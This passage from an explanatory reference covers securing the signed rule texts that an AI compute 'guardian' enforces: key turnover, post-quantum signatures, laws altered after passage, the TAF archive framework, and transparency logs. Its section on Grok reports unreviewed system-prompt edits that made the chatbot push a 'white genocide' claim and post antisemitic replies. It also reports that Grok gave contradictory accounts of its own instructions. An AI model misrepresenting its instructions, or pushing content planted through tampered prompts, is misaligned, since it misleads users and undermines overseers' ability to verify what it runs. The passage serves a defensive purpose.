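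Bybit's wallet also accepted far more kinds of instruction than Bybit needed. Rivas and colleagues argue that a simpler program, limited to ordinary transfers, would have produced messages people could read. A guardian's approvers could likewise use keys valid only for replacing the rule text, while changes to the list of keys would require the root role. The article also suggests that an internal service that checks transactions against fixed policies might have stopped the theft. For a guardian, such a service could reject any "typing correction" that changes a number. It would have to run separately from the proposal system, because otherwise someone who altered one could alter both.

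### Lost keys and departing staff

An organization should treat a lost key as a stolen one, because it rarely knows which has happened. It signs a new list that replaces the lost key, and it has to do this while enough old root keys remain to sign the list. Otherwise it would have to update each guardian some other way, perhaps by sending a technician.

When an approver leaves, the organization cannot be sure that they have destroyed their key, so it must remove that key from the list the guardian accepts. This can unexpectedly invalidate the current rules. Suppose a rule needs three signatures, and one of the three approvers who signed the 10^26 rule has since left. Once the guardian has the new list, only two of the signatures count, and a guardian that downloads the rule again will reject it. Another approver should therefore sign the rule before the list changes.

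When an approver leaves, the remaining holders of a threshold key can create new shares of the same secret key without changing the guardian's public key, but the old shares still work together. In the toy example, the holders would keep the 7 and replace the random number 9, but the old shares of 16 and 2 would still lead to 7. If enough former approvers have kept their old shares, they can sign together, and only a new key pair will stop them.

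IANA plans for turnover in people and equipment. Between November 2023 and November 2025, its ceremony agendas included replacing five cryptographic officers and two of the people who hold recovery cards. The agendas for April and August 2026 included destroying four old signing modules. IANA also generated a root key in April 2023 that it never used, because a hardware upgrade required a new one, which it generated a year later.

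### Signatures that resist quantum computers

A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could work out a secret key from its public key in the signature schemes now in common use. An attacker with such a computer could sign a limit of 10^27 without approaching any of the approvers. None is publicly known to exist. Hash functions such as SHA-256 are much less vulnerable to quantum computers.

NIST published two replacement signature standards in August 2024. ML-DSA (FIPS 204) relies on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, while SLH-DSA (FIPS 205) relies only on hash functions. In November 2024, NIST released a draft plan to disallow the older public-key signatures after 2035 and discourage their weaker versions after 2030. The three signature schemes that the TUF specification recommends are all of the older kind, but users can substitute others.

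The new signatures are much longer. An Ed25519 signature, one of TUF's current options, takes 64 bytes, while the shortest ML-DSA signature takes 2,420 and the shortest SLH-DSA signature 7,856. The extra length hardly matters for a rule text that changes a few times a year, but it matters a great deal for DNS, whose answers normally have to fit into small packets. Root.cz's *Výzvy při nasazení postkvantových algoritmů v DNSSEC* reports that the internet company Cloudflare began checking quantum-resistant DNSSEC signatures in September 2026, but that full protection needs support at every level up to the root, which is not yet common. Changing even one algorithm at the root is slow. ICANN's *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) summarizes a two-month consultation on a new algorithm for the root key, with responses ranging from broad support to technical concerns.

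A guardian with its root public key fixed permanently in hardware would be the most exposed. If a data centre installs one in 2027 and uses it for ten years, it will outlast NIST's proposed deadline. Such a device should require two valid signatures for each root key from the start, one of the older kind and one of the newer, so that an attacker has to break both.

The choice between separate and shared keys also affects the move to quantum-resistant signatures. FROST makes an older kind of signature that a quantum computer could forge. Researchers have proposed threshold versions of ML-DSA, but these have been tested much less. Approvers who sign separately can switch to ML-DSA or SLH-DSA one at a time, as long as the guardian can check the new signatures.

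## Keeping the published text identical to the approved text

A signature protects a file only after the approvers sign it, and only for people who check the signature. Someone may alter a rule between the vote and the signing, or a printed or posted copy that readers trust without checking. Legislatures have the same problem, because clerks, printers and officials handle a law after the members have agreed on its wording.

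### Three texts that changed on the way

In July 2005 the US Congress passed a highway bill with more than 6,000 earmarks, sums set aside for particular local projects. One of them gave $10 million for widening Interstate 75 in southwest Florida. In the bill that reached the president, the entry instead read "Coconut Rd. interchange I-75/ Lee County", according to the watchdog group Taxpayers for Common Sense. Local officials had not asked for an interchange. The head of a regional planning organization later asked a retired congressional liaison to find out where it had come from.

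The wording changed during enrollment, when clerks prepare the final copy of a bill for signature. Roll Call's *Young Defends Coconut Road Project* (2008) reports that Don Young, the Alaska congressman who had chaired the House transportation committee, admitted that an aide had engineered the change, apparently by verbally instructing the enrollment clerk. Young pointed out that clerks had made another change at the same stage, specifying that the Jacksonville mentioned ten times in the bill was the one in Florida. But that edit clarified where the money should go, while the Coconut Road edit sent money to a different project. Taxpayers for Common Sense told the House ethics committee in a letter that it had found no other earmark whose substance changed during enrollment.

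County officials voted several times not to use the money. In April 2008 the House passed a bill that returned the money to widening the interstate and asked the Justice Department to investigate. Prosecutors never charged Young.

In May 2010, Kenya's government printed a draft constitution for a referendum. Clause 24 allowed the law to limit a right so that one person's use of it "does not prejudice the rights and fundamental freedoms of others". In an estimated 20,000 copies, the words "national security" appeared after "prejudice", which would have given future governments a much broader reason to restrict rights. The Daily Nation, which says it broke the story, followed the slow police inquiry in *Proposed law*.

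Attorney General Amos Wako had certified a draft without the two words. He revealed that the national intelligence service had asked for them earlier and that he had refused. Suspicion fell on the service, but the police report blamed an employee of the Government Printer who was in charge of filming the final copy. According to the Daily Nation's *No end to draft's illegal edit puzzle*, investigators could not establish the employee's motive or who, if anyone, had influenced the employee. Kenyans approved the constitution that August without the extra words.

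In Nepal the text changed earlier, between a committee's decision and the full House's vote. In 2025 the committee agreed that civil servants should wait two years after leaving their jobs before taking another government post. The bill that the House of Representatives passed on 29 June included this "cooling-off period". But a new sub-clause exempted constitutional and diplomatic appointments made by the government, according to Himal Press' *Federal Civil Service Bill* (2025). eKantipur's *'Cooling off period': Cheating in the name of discussion* (2025) quotes both provisions and concludes that the exemption made the cooling-off period ineffective. The Kathmandu Post's *Lawmakers demand probe into civil service bill tampering* (2025) reports that half of the committee's 24 members, including its chair, Ramhari Khatiwada, took the matter to the Speaker.

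A special committee of seven members investigated. All seven believed somebody had tampered with the bill deliberately, according to an article published shortly before their report (Mahara, 2025, *The conclusion of the investigation committee that was deliberately messed up*). The report itself was more cautious about intent, blaming systemic negligence, a lack of diligence and institutional failure (Poudel, 2025, *Probe finds widespread negligence in civil service bill tampering*). It also held Khatiwada morally responsible and raised concerns about senior bureaucrats who had opposed the cooling-off period (The Kathmandu Post, 2025, *Special committee recommends action against Ramhari Khatiwada for tampering with 'cooling-off period'*). Khatiwada resigned as chair. The investigation confirmed that the House had voted on a text his committee had not agreed to, but did not establish that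 anyone had planned the change.

### Nigeria's two sets of tax laws

The most extensive alterations were in Nigeria. President Bola Tinubu signed four tax acts on 26 June 2025, and the government then published them in its official gazette. The accounting firm KPMG had already written a newsletter about one of the acts, using the harmonised version that both chambers of parliament had agreed on. In July, KPMG's *Updates on the Nigeria Tax Act 2025* (2025) reported that some provisions in the gazette differed from that version, and called the changes "refinements".

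Parliament took up the matter only on 17 December. Premium Times' *How FG allegedly altered tax reform laws passed by National Assembly* reports that Abdulsamad Dasuki, a member of the House of Representatives, had compared the gazette with the harmonised bills and the official record of the votes, and told the House that they did not match. Taiwo Oyedele, chairman of the president's tax committee, replied that the material circulating in the media was fake. He also said that he had no copy of the certified bills to compare with the gazette, according to Channels Television's *Presidency Clarifies Controversy On Alleged Discrepancies In Tax Laws*.

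Parliament's leaders then told its clerk to have the acts gazetted again and to issue certified copies of what the chambers had passed, according to Nairametrics' *National Assembly orders review, re-gazetting of Nigeria tax laws* (2025). The copies came out in early January 2026, just after the laws took effect. These are some of the differences that Essien, in *House Minority Caucus Confirms Alterations To Gazetted Tax Laws*, and TheNigeriaLawyer's *National Assembly CTCs expose post-passage alteration of Nigeria's tax laws* list:

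| Subject | Certified text | First gazette |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting threshold for individuals | ₦50 million | ₦25 million |
| Reporting threshold for companies | ₦250 million | ₦100 million |
| Suspected tax offences | Tax officials may investigate | They may also have suspects arrested |
| Selling seized goods | Needs a court order | Needs no court order |
| Tax on petroleum operations | Computed in the currency of the transaction | Computed in US dollars |
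| Reports to parliament | Quarterly and annual | Requirement missing |

The certified copies leave little doubt that the texts differed. The House acknowledged in a statement, quoted by the newspaper Leadership, that inconsistent versions were in circulation. It is less clear who changed them. A committee of the opposition minority caucus accused the executive of illegally altering the law to tax more people, but the committee had an obvious political interest and asked for more time to investigate. The deputy spokesman of the House dismissed its report as overtaken by events, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026). When TheNigeriaLawyer described the certified copies, nobody had explained the changes or taken responsibility for them.

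Sources disagree about some of the changes. The caucus committee found a new clause requiring taxpayers to deposit 20% of a disputed sum before certain appeals. Oyedele said this clause was in a draft of the gazette but not in the final version. TheNigeriaLawyer describes the addition to the same section as a right of appeal to higher courts. The committee counted at least three versions of the act in circulation, so they may have been reading different documents.

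On 5 January the tax authority's chairman said that it had to enforce the laws in the gazette, not parliament's versions. A guardian AI would likewise enforce whatever file its operators loaded. According to Tyessi (2026), in *Tax Law*, a civic group asked a West African regional court in February to annul the gazetted tax administration act or recognise only the version parliament had passed, and to compensate anyone who had lost money.

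### Certified copies and independent custodians

A certified copy is a copy that a named official has declared true to the original. It can settle an argument about wording quickly if someone other than the suspected culprit holds it and others can see it. Kenya's attorney general had a certified draft that the printer could not alter. Nigerians had to wait six months after the president's signature for a certified copy, and until then even the head of the tax committee could claim that he had nothing to compare.

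An organization that approves rules for a guardian can publish the certified text and its hash as soon as the vote ends, and each approver can keep a copy. Anyone can then hash the file on the website, the file the approvers are about to sign and the file being sent to the operators, and compare the results within seconds. Publishing after the vote would have been too late in Nepal, where the members voted on a text that had already changed. The organization should therefore record a hash each time the text passes from one group to another, starting when the reviewers finish, and someone should explain every difference in writing before the next group receives the text. This safeguard fails if a clerk accepts corrections over the telephone, as apparently happened with Coconut Road.

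Comparing hashes works only if everyone hashes the canonical plain text. A printed gazette adds page numbers, columns and hyphens, but if software generates that layout from the plain text, people can check it by generating it again and comparing the results.

Several custodians are safer than one, because an attacker then has to alter every copy or explain why they differ. Libraries already do this with LOCKSS ("Lots of Copies Keep Stuff Safe"), a system that lets them compare their copies without having to trust one another. But Vaderna, Nikolić and colleagues point out in *Enhancing Legal Document Security and Accessibility with TAF* that LOCKSS takes its first copy from the web without checking it against a trusted original. If every library had copied Nigeria's first gazette, they would all have held the same wrong text.

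In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Legal Material Act (UELMA), a 2011 model law that more than 20 states have enacted, turns some of these precautions into duties. A state that makes an electronic version of its law official must give readers a way to confirm that a copy is authentic, and it must preserve earlier versions and keep them available to the public. Courts presume that an authenticated copy is accurate, and anyone who disputes this must prove that it is not. The act leaves each state to choose the technology. However, it covers the copy that the official publisher issues, so a state could fulfil every duty and still authenticate the wrong words if a clerk had changed the text before the publisher received it.

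### When courts won't look behind the text

Proving that a published law differs from the one the members passed may not help in court. American federal courts follow the enrolled bill rule, which the Supreme Court laid down in *Marshall Field & Co. v. Clark* (1892). Once the presiding officers of both chambers have signed a bill and the president has approved it, the courts treat it as the bill that Congress passed, even if the chambers' records show otherwise. In that case, the Court rejected importers' argument that a tariff act was invalid because a section had dropped out between the vote and the signing.

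Under the rule, a federal appeals court in 2007 let stand a law that the House and Senate had passed in different versions. The Senate had voted to limit Medicare payments for certain medical equipment to 13 months, but a clerk mistakenly wrote 36 in the copy sent to the House, and the House voted on that copy. The bill that President George W. Bush signed in February 2006 had the Senate's number. The court refused to check the signed bill against what each chamber had passed.

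The enrolled bill rule lets people rely on the printed text of a law, which nobody could do if any taxpayer could challenge it by searching for discrepancies in old records. The rule also keeps judges from investigating how another branch of government runs its affairs. But it leaves the legislature to correct its own mistakes, and the people who benefit from a mistake may have enough votes to keep it. Taxpayers for Common Sense argued that the Coconut Road edit apparently violated the Constitution's procedure for making laws, but anyone who took that argument to a federal court would have had to overcome the rule. Courts in some American states are more willing to consult the legislature's records.

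A guardian that accepts any text with three valid signatures applies a version of the enrolled bill rule. This is sensible for a machine, because an attacker could otherwise use forged minutes to make it ignore the signed limit. The people in charge of the guardian should have more freedom to question the signed text. Before any dispute arises, they can agree whether the signed file or the record of the vote takes precedence, who decides, and which limit applies in the meantime. If the two versions set limits of 10^26 and 10^27, the lower one is the safer temporary choice, although someone could then invent a dispute to delay a legitimate increase.

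### What a chain of hashes proves

A recorded hash can reveal a change to one version of a rule. Over several years, an organization also needs to know that nobody has removed, inserted or reordered versions. Software developers have the same need and usually rely on Git, a program that records every saved version of the files in a collection called a repository.

Each saved version, or commit, has an identifier computed by hashing the files together with the previous commit's identifier. The toy hash from earlier in this reference, which gave 5084 for the original rule and 3195 for the altered one, can show the effect. Suppose each commit's identifier is the previous identifier times 31, plus the hash of the new text, keeping only the last four digits. The first commit has no predecessor, so its identifier is 5084. If the second version of the rule has a hash of 1200, the second identifier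 is 5084 × 31 + 1200 = 158,804, which leaves 8804.

Now somebody replaces the first version with the altered rule. The first identifier becomes 3195, and the second becomes 3195 × 31 + 1200 = 100,245, which leaves 0245. The second version's identifier has changed even though its text has not, so anyone who wrote down 8804 can detect a change anywhere in the earlier history.

Someone who did not write down 8804 would see nothing wrong, because the identifiers 3195 and 0245 form just as consistent a chain as 5084 and 8804. Whoever controls the server can recalculate all of them in moments. Vaderna and colleagues describe how an attacker can exploit this weakness by rewriting the history, removing commits, or moving the label that marks the current version to an unrelated version. A malicious server can also show different histories to different people. An auditor might download the chain ending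 in 8804 while the guardian's operators receive the one ending in 0245, and both would look complete.

Signing each commit is not enough, because Git has no policy on whose signatures count (Yelgundhalli and Cappos, 2024, *Introducing gittuf*). Many repositories also still use SHA-1, an older hash function for which researchers have produced two different files with the same hash. Git now supports SHA-256, but switching an existing repository changes every identifier in it, including any that people have cited or signed.

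### How The Archive Framework works

The Archive Framework (TAF) combines Git's hash chain with the signing roles and thresholds of The Update Framework (TUF). The non-profit Open Law Library created TAF in 2019 with researchers at New York University. Vaderna and colleagues presented the design at a security conference in February 2026.

TAF keeps the legal texts in Git repositories and the signed records used to verify them in a separate authentication repository. Suppose the approvers adopt version 8 of the data-centre rule. Staff save it in the text repository, and Git computes its commit identifier. Staff then write that identifier into a file in the authentication repository, and enough key holders sign to meet the threshold. The keys ideally stay on separate hardware devices. Someone who breaks into the hosting account can still add a commit with the limit changed to 10^27, but no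 signed record will list its identifier, so TAF will reject it.

One identifier covers every file in a repository, which matters for Washington, D.C., because its legal code fills tens of thousands of files. TAF also lets publishers give one group keys that are valid only for the legal text and another group keys that are valid only for the design of the web pages. Someone who stole a web designer's key could then damage the layout but not change the legal text.

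A program called the updater runs on each user's computer and checks, in order, every revision of the authentication repository made since the last one it verified. If a revision fails, the updater stops and keeps the last valid one. One of the developers' tests shows why the order matters. An attacker adds an unsigned change, and a careless publisher downloads it, builds on it and signs the result. The newest revision has a valid signature, but the updater still stops at the earlier, unsigned one.

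TUF alone would not be enough for this purpose, because it verifies only the latest version and treats an old one as a possible rollback. That suits software updates, where nobody should install an outdated version. But judges often need the exact wording of a law on the day something happened, and anyone investigating a guardian will need the rule it was enforcing when it allowed a particular run.

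TAF therefore lets publishers attach dates to each version and sign those dates together with the version's identifier. A law can have one date for its adoption, another for when it takes effect, and more for later corrections. Suppose a typing error set the published limit at 10^27 operations, so a guardian allowed a run of 5 × 10^26 on 3 March. On 10 March the organization corrected the limit to 10^26 and backdated the correction to 1 March. The run was forbidden under the corrected rule, but the guardian correctly followed the text available at the time. TAF keeps both versions with their signed dates, so an investigator can attribute the forbidden run to the typing error rather than to a fault in the guardian.

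A rule that takes effect in the future waits in a separate branch (a parallel line of versions) until an automatic process adds it to the main branch. TAF has no secure clock of its own and relies on the publisher's system for the time, so someone who tampered with that system's clock might bring a rule into force too early or too late.

Finally, libraries and archives can keep independent copies, called mirrors, of a publisher's repository. Before making one, a library contacts the publisher to confirm the correct starting point. It then checks each update and keeps a signed record of the versions it saw. If the publisher later deletes a version, the library's record shows that it existed. Nikolić, Vaderna and colleagues write in *Building Networks of Trust for Legal Preservation with TAF* that such institutions "witness rather than vote". The first library to take part, the National Indian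 Law Library, mirrors the laws of five tribal governments. It runs the checks every 24 hours without dedicated hardware, but its staff still decide when to update the public website.

### Attacks that TAF stops, and two that it doesn't

TAF's developers considered three kinds of attacker. A state might manipulate internet traffic and force a cloud company to cooperate, but they assume it cannot reach keys stored offline. An insider, or someone who has taken over an insider's account, might control one signing device. An outside attacker might get into the hosting service or the software that prepares the texts. The developers assume that some attackers will get into accounts and servers, so they concentrate on making sure that users reject what these attackers publish, and do not try to keep them out.

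They then simulated several attacks:

| What the attacker does | Result |
|---|---|
| Adds an altered text to the text repository | Users keep the last signed version, and a full check reports the intruder's commit |
| Also edits the record of valid commits, but has no keys | The updater rejects the change |
| Presents old records that still have valid signatures | The updater sees a lower version number and rejects them |
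| Changes the signed date on a version | The updater rejects it |
| Steals the snapshot and timestamp keys and one root key, when the root role requires more than one | The updater rejects the change |
| Deletes the newest versions from every repository | Existing users detect it, but new users do not |
| Obtains enough keys for every role | The updater accepts the altered text without an alarm |

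In these tests, the developers used attacks that they had designed TAF to resist, so the results show that it works as intended but not that it is unbreakable. They have published the scripts, so others can repeat the tests.

In the first unsolved attack, a new user has no older copy to reveal that versions are missing. If an attacker deleted version 8 of the data-centre rule everywhere, a guardian installed the next day could accept version 7 and its higher limit. Vaderna and colleagues note in their conference slides that the user can discover the deletion only with a trusted mirror or an earlier copy. Operators who install a guardian should therefore compare its starting version with at least one mirror that the publisher does not control.

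TAF cannot stop the second attack, because it accepts any text that enough key holders have signed. If the officials who prepared Nigeria's gazette had held the keys, they could have signed the altered tax acts, and every copy would have passed TAF's checks. The keys should therefore stay with the people who approve a text, not with those who publish it. The developers are testing a way to extend the signed record back to the publisher's original source files. This could help locate a change, but a bad edit by an authorized person would still look authorized.

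Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. On a fast desktop computer, the updater checked all 3,346 signed revisions from the city of San Mateo in about 21 seconds, and checked a single new one in less than a third of a second. Loading about 57,000 of the city's files took under five minutes with TAF and nearly two days with LOCKSS. This difference in loading time is weak evidence about security, because LOCKSS collects files by crawling web pages and does a different job.

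### Fourteen publishers and some open problems

Vaderna and colleagues report that 14 American jurisdictions publish laws with TAF, including Washington, D.C., Baltimore, San Mateo and several tribal governments. At the end of 2025, Maryland became the first state to publish its regulations this way, according to NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *Preserving the Letter and the Context of the Law Through TAF*. These deployments are good evidence that clerks and lawyers can use such a system in their daily work, but the developers describe no case in which it has defeated a real attacker.

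The staff had to stop quietly overwriting mistakes, because TAF keeps the mistake and adds the correction as a new signed version. The developers persuaded them that a text that was official for even one day should stay on record as the law of that day. While preparing their collections for TAF, several publishers found missing paragraphs and wrong numbering that dated back to the 1970s. Nobody suggests that these errors were sabotage, but a deliberate gap could also go unnoticed for decades.

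Training and technical help may account for part of this success. All the users attended training sessions, and a study of whether non-technical clerks can replace keys and recover from a rollback on their own was still in progress. The updater also protects only the readers who run it, and anyone who just opens a web page is still trusting the website. A guardian's operators, by contrast, can require the check every time they install a rule.

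Like TUF, TAF depends on a trusted starting point, which security engineers call trust on first use. If a library or an operator starts with a forged repository, every later check will accept the forger's updates. Comparing the commit identifier with one on a web page doesn't rule this out, because the forger may also control the page. The publisher could give the operator the identifier in person when the guardian is installed, which would be easier to do for a few data centres than for every citizen who wants to read the law.

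Reliance on Git limits how long the evidence will last. The present deployments still use SHA-1 and aim to keep texts verifiable for about ten years. Keeping them verifiable for several decades will require new hash functions and signatures. An organization starting a new repository for a guardian's rules can avoid part of the problem by choosing SHA-256, if its hosting service supports it.

The hardest problem is a coordinated rewrite. A government could order every publisher and library in its territory to replace the same page of history, leaving the original only on a foreign mirror. TAF can show that the copies disagree, but it cannot decide which is right. Choosing the version with the most copies would select the forgery. Whoever settles the dispute has to consider who could have pressured each custodian. A company's rule text raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Five mirrors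 on servers that the company rents might all change on one executive's instruction, while a single copy at a foreign university would not.

### gittuf for the drafts

A related tool, gittuf, protects a Git repository while people are still working in it. Its rules specify whose keys may change which parts of the repository, and users can check that each change obeyed those rules instead of relying on the hosting company. Yelgundhalli and Cappos announced an early test version in January 2024. Vaderna and colleagues consider gittuf better suited to fast, repeated software releases, and TAF to texts that change occasionally and need stronger protection. In their comparison, gittuf can authenticate past versions but has no signed legal dates and no system of independent mirrors. Cappos helped develop both tools, so the comparison is not independent, but using them for these different purposes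 is reasonable. For a guardian's rules, gittuf could stop a drafter from editing another team's annex, and TAF could protect the text once the approvers have voted.

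## Public logs and outside monitoring

Libraries that mirror laws with TAF keep full copies, so they can notice when a publisher deletes or rewrites a version. Few readers will do this, but a transparency log gives them an easier way to check. It is a public list that an operator can add entries to, but nobody can remove or alter an entry unnoticed. The largest such logs record the certificates that websites use to prove their identity.

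### A break-in that nobody announced

A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular website. Browsers accept certificates from many companies, called certificate authorities, and any of them can vouch for any site. In July 2011 an intruder broke into one of them, the Dutch company DigiNotar, and issued more than 500 false certificates. Somebody used one of these to intercept the connections of about 300,000 Google users, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar noticed the intrusion that month but did not disclose it. The false Google certificate was discovered in late August, when an Iranian user's browser rejected it and he asked about the warning on a Google forum.

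Google's engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, a system in which authorities use public logs to record the certificates they issue. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, later revised the design in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021). When an authority submits a certificate, the log's operator returns a signed timestamp as a promise to add the certificate within a set time. Chrome and Safari reject new certificates that lack timestamps from several logs. Anyone who has seen a timestamp can later demand proof that the certificate is in the log, and the IETF treats an operator's failure to provide that proof as evidence that the log is not working correctly.

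Website owners, or services they hire, can search the logs for certificates they never requested. The attackers who diverted Softaculous's traffic in 2026 had obtained a valid certificate for its domains. That certificate probably appeared in the logs soon afterwards, but someone had to be checking the logs to notice it.

### A tree of four rule versions

To build a log, the operator hashes each entry, then combines the hashes in pairs, repeating the pairing until one hash is left. The structure is called a Merkle tree, after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, and the last hash is its root. For example, an operator could use the toy hash to build a tree from four versions of the data-centre rule. The original has a hash of 5084, and the next three might have 1200, 4310 and 2750. The operator combines two hashes by multiplying the left one by 31, adding the right one and keeping the last four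 digits.

```
                    root: 9284
                  /            \
              8804              6360
             /    \            /    \
          5084    1200      4310    2750
           |       |         |       |
          v1      v2        v3      v4
```

The first two versions combine to 8804, as they did in the chain of commits. If someone replaces version 1 with the altered rule, whose hash is 3195, the root changes from 9284 to 3955. The operator signs the root together with the number of entries. This signed tree head commits the operator to every version and their order.

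A guardian that receives version 3 can check that this version is in the log without downloading the other versions. It computes the hash 4310 from the text, and the operator supplies two more hashes, 2750 and 8804, which form an inclusion proof. The guardian finds that 4310 × 31 + 2750 leaves 6360, and that 8804 × 31 + 6360 leaves 9284, which matches the signed root.

Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to this proof, because it adds one level to the tree. The proof needs two hashes for four entries, three for eight, and 20 for 1,048,576 (2^20). With 32-byte SHA-256 hashes, the proof for a log of a million entries fits into 640 bytes.

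A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries since an earlier date. Suppose an auditor saved the root, 8804, when the log held two versions. The operator now supplies 6360, the hash of the new tree's right half. The auditor computes 8804 × 31 + 6360 and keeps the last four digits, which gives the new root, 9284, so the new tree begins with the same two versions. If somebody had swapped in the altered rule, the left half would hash to 0245 instead of 8804. With a real hash function, the operator could not then produce a proof connecting the saved root to the new one.

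### One log with two histories

Neither proof shows whether everyone has the same root. Like a malicious Git server, a dishonest operator could present a split view, showing the guardian one history and everyone else another, each with a valid signature and valid proofs.

Independent witnesses can expose a log operator who shows different histories to different people. Each witness keeps the latest tree head it has seen and countersigns a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. Once a witness has countersigned one history, the operator can't produce a valid proof connecting it to the other. *Witnessing Sigstore's transparency log from the Ethereum blockchain* describes how a program can use witnesses by accepting an entry only if the inclusion proof is valid, the tree head carries the operator's signature and some countersignatures, and no witness has returned a different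 head.

If the guardian requires too few countersignatures, an operator can get two conflicting histories signed. With five witnesses and a requirement of two, the operator can show one history to two honest witnesses and another to two more. If the guardian requires three, the operator needs one dishonest witness who will sign both histories, and if it requires four, the operator needs three. When the guardian requires k of n witnesses, and k is more than half of n, the operator needs 2k − n dishonest ones. But if the guardian requires four of five, a new rule can't take effect while two witnesses are offline. The people monitoring the log must also rely on the same witnesses as the guardian, or the operator could show each set of witnesses a different history.

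Software projects already use such logs. According to transparency.dev's *Can I get a witness network*, the first significant witness network covered logs for Android, Linux firmware and code written in Go, along with the more general logs of Sigstore and Sigsum. Sigsum comes closest to what a guardian needs. Programs that use it reject any signature missing from the public log, and monitors can alert the key's owner (Rudberg 2026, *Named policies for Sigsum*). Thieves who used stolen keys to sign a limit of 10^27 would have to put the signature in the public log before the guardian accepted the limit.

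Coverage is still uneven. After a meeting in 2025, the Linux distribution Debian had only rough notes for a package log. The Debian Wiki records that participants wanted more than one log and several witnesses, so that one failure would not stop everything. Certificate logs are more mature, and new operators still join. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* reports that Google and Apple added the company's logs to their trusted lists in October 2025. But large certificate authorities rely on a few logs. In April 2026, Valsorda's *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard* showed that DigiCert used Google's logs and DigiCert's own. An AI model wrote the code behind these figures and Valsorda had not read it, so the figures need confirmation. Engineers are also designing certificates with logging built in, partly because quantum-resistant signatures would make each log entry larger.

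### The changes to Grok's instructions

A chatbot's system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer places ahead of each user's messages. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found a new line in its prompt: "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI removed the line once people pointed it out. In *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, Nolan (2025) reports that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation. Babuschkin said the employee had come from OpenAI and not yet absorbed xAI's culture, and that Musk had no part in the change. He argued that the system was working as it should, because xAI had left the prompt open for users to read.

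Openness led to a quick correction, but an employee had been able to change what Grok told the public without a second person's consent, and xAI did not fix that weakness well enough. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed the chatbot's prompt on X, Musk's social network. Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, one user had asked how often HBO had renamed its streaming service and another had asked about a baseball player's salary.

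This time xAI had a review process for prompt changes, but the person who changed the prompt bypassed it. The company restored the old prompt and promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, add checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour team to catch bad answers that automated systems missed. It did not name the person, as Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) points out, or say publicly what happened to the staff involved.

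The accounts of who made both changes come from xAI. A company has an obvious reason to blame one careless or disobedient employee rather than its management, though its account may still be true. A signed record of who approved each version of the prompt could have supported xAI's account. The chatbot's own answers were unreliable because they conflicted. It told some users that its creators had instructed it to accept the genocide claim, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), but denied to CNBC that it had been programmed to promote the claim. Asking a guardian which rules it follows would be equally unreliable, so proving what it has loaded takes other methods, such as attestation by its hardware.

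In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic replies. In a statement reposted in *Groks instructies*, xAI blamed an update to code that fed the bot, which left it susceptible to extremist posts on X. The update was active for 16 hours, although xAI had promised round-the-clock monitoring two months earlier. xAI's explanation quoted an instruction telling Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison looked for this line in the history of xAI's public prompt repository and did not find it. He concluded that updating the repository manually was inadequate and that xAI should publish each new prompt automatically.

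Days later, xAI changed Grok 4's prompt to discourage the model from searching for Musk's opinions when users asked for its own. The change appeared in the repository, so Willison (2025) could link to the exact wording, including a new line requiring "independent analysis". The public record therefore contained the wording of a repair that xAI wanted people to see, but not the wording it had blamed for the harm.

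The record then fell behind or stopped. In late October 2025, xAI's GitHub page listed the latest update as 2 September. By the end of May 2026, SourcePulse's page for *grok-prompts* listed the last change as six months earlier and rated the project's responsiveness "Inactive". Outsiders could not tell whether xAI had left its prompts unchanged for half a year or had stopped publishing them. The published files are also templates that software fills in before the model reads them.

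Nothing prevented Grok from running on a prompt that xAI had not published. Certificate Transparency avoids this problem because browsers refuse a certificate that lacks evidence of logging. A guardian could apply a similar check by rejecting any rule text that lacks an inclusion proof and enough countersignatures.

### What the developers publish

OpenAI and Anthropic publish longer texts than xAI does, including general statements of how their models should behave.

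| | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main texts | Model Spec | Constitution for Claude, and system prompts for its apps | System prompts for Grok |
| Versions and dates | Dated updates, with old versions archived since February 2025 | Constitution dated January 2026, and prompts since August 2024 | GitHub history since May 2025 |
| Reasons for changes | Summaries, with a longer explanation for some | Constitution sets out its reasoning, and the company promised to log prompt changes | Public statements after some incidents |
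| Who approved a change | A group of staff, without names | No names with each change | No names |
| Known gaps | Some internal policies | Prompts for the programming interface, as of July 2025 | The line that xAI blamed in July 2025 |

The Model Spec has the clearest procedure. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee can propose a change and that people from many departments approve the final version. OpenAI had warned in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it would not write a blog post for every update, but its *Model Release Notes* summarize the updates of September, October and December 2025 and August 2026. The August summary ends with "a few other small changes and copy edits", which could cover a changed exponent. Readers can still find such a change by comparing the versions that OpenAI archives on GitHub. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI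 Models Updates & Release Notes*, OpenAI reorganized the whole text around five values in October 2026 and dropped most of its detailed guidance on style. A simple comparison with the previous version would flag almost every line, so readers would have to rely more on OpenAI's own explanation.

In the Model Spec, OpenAI also promises never to use system messages in its own products, such as ChatGPT, to intentionally compromise objectivity. Outsiders cannot check this directly without reading those messages, and in July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI did not publish them. When OpenAI changed the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant in January 2026, its release notes described the intended effect but did not include the new text. According to the same notes, OpenAI reduced GPT-5.2's thinking time in two modes on 10 January and unintentionally reduced it in a third mode. It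 announced the mistake and restored the setting 25 days later.

Anthropic released *Claude's Constitution* (2026) for anyone to reuse. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits the company with industry-leading transparency for publishing this kind of text and system prompts. In 2025, however, the published prompts left out descriptions of the tools Claude could use, according to Willison. For a guardian, omitted text like this could matter as much as the main rule, since a tool's description may determine what the guardian checks.

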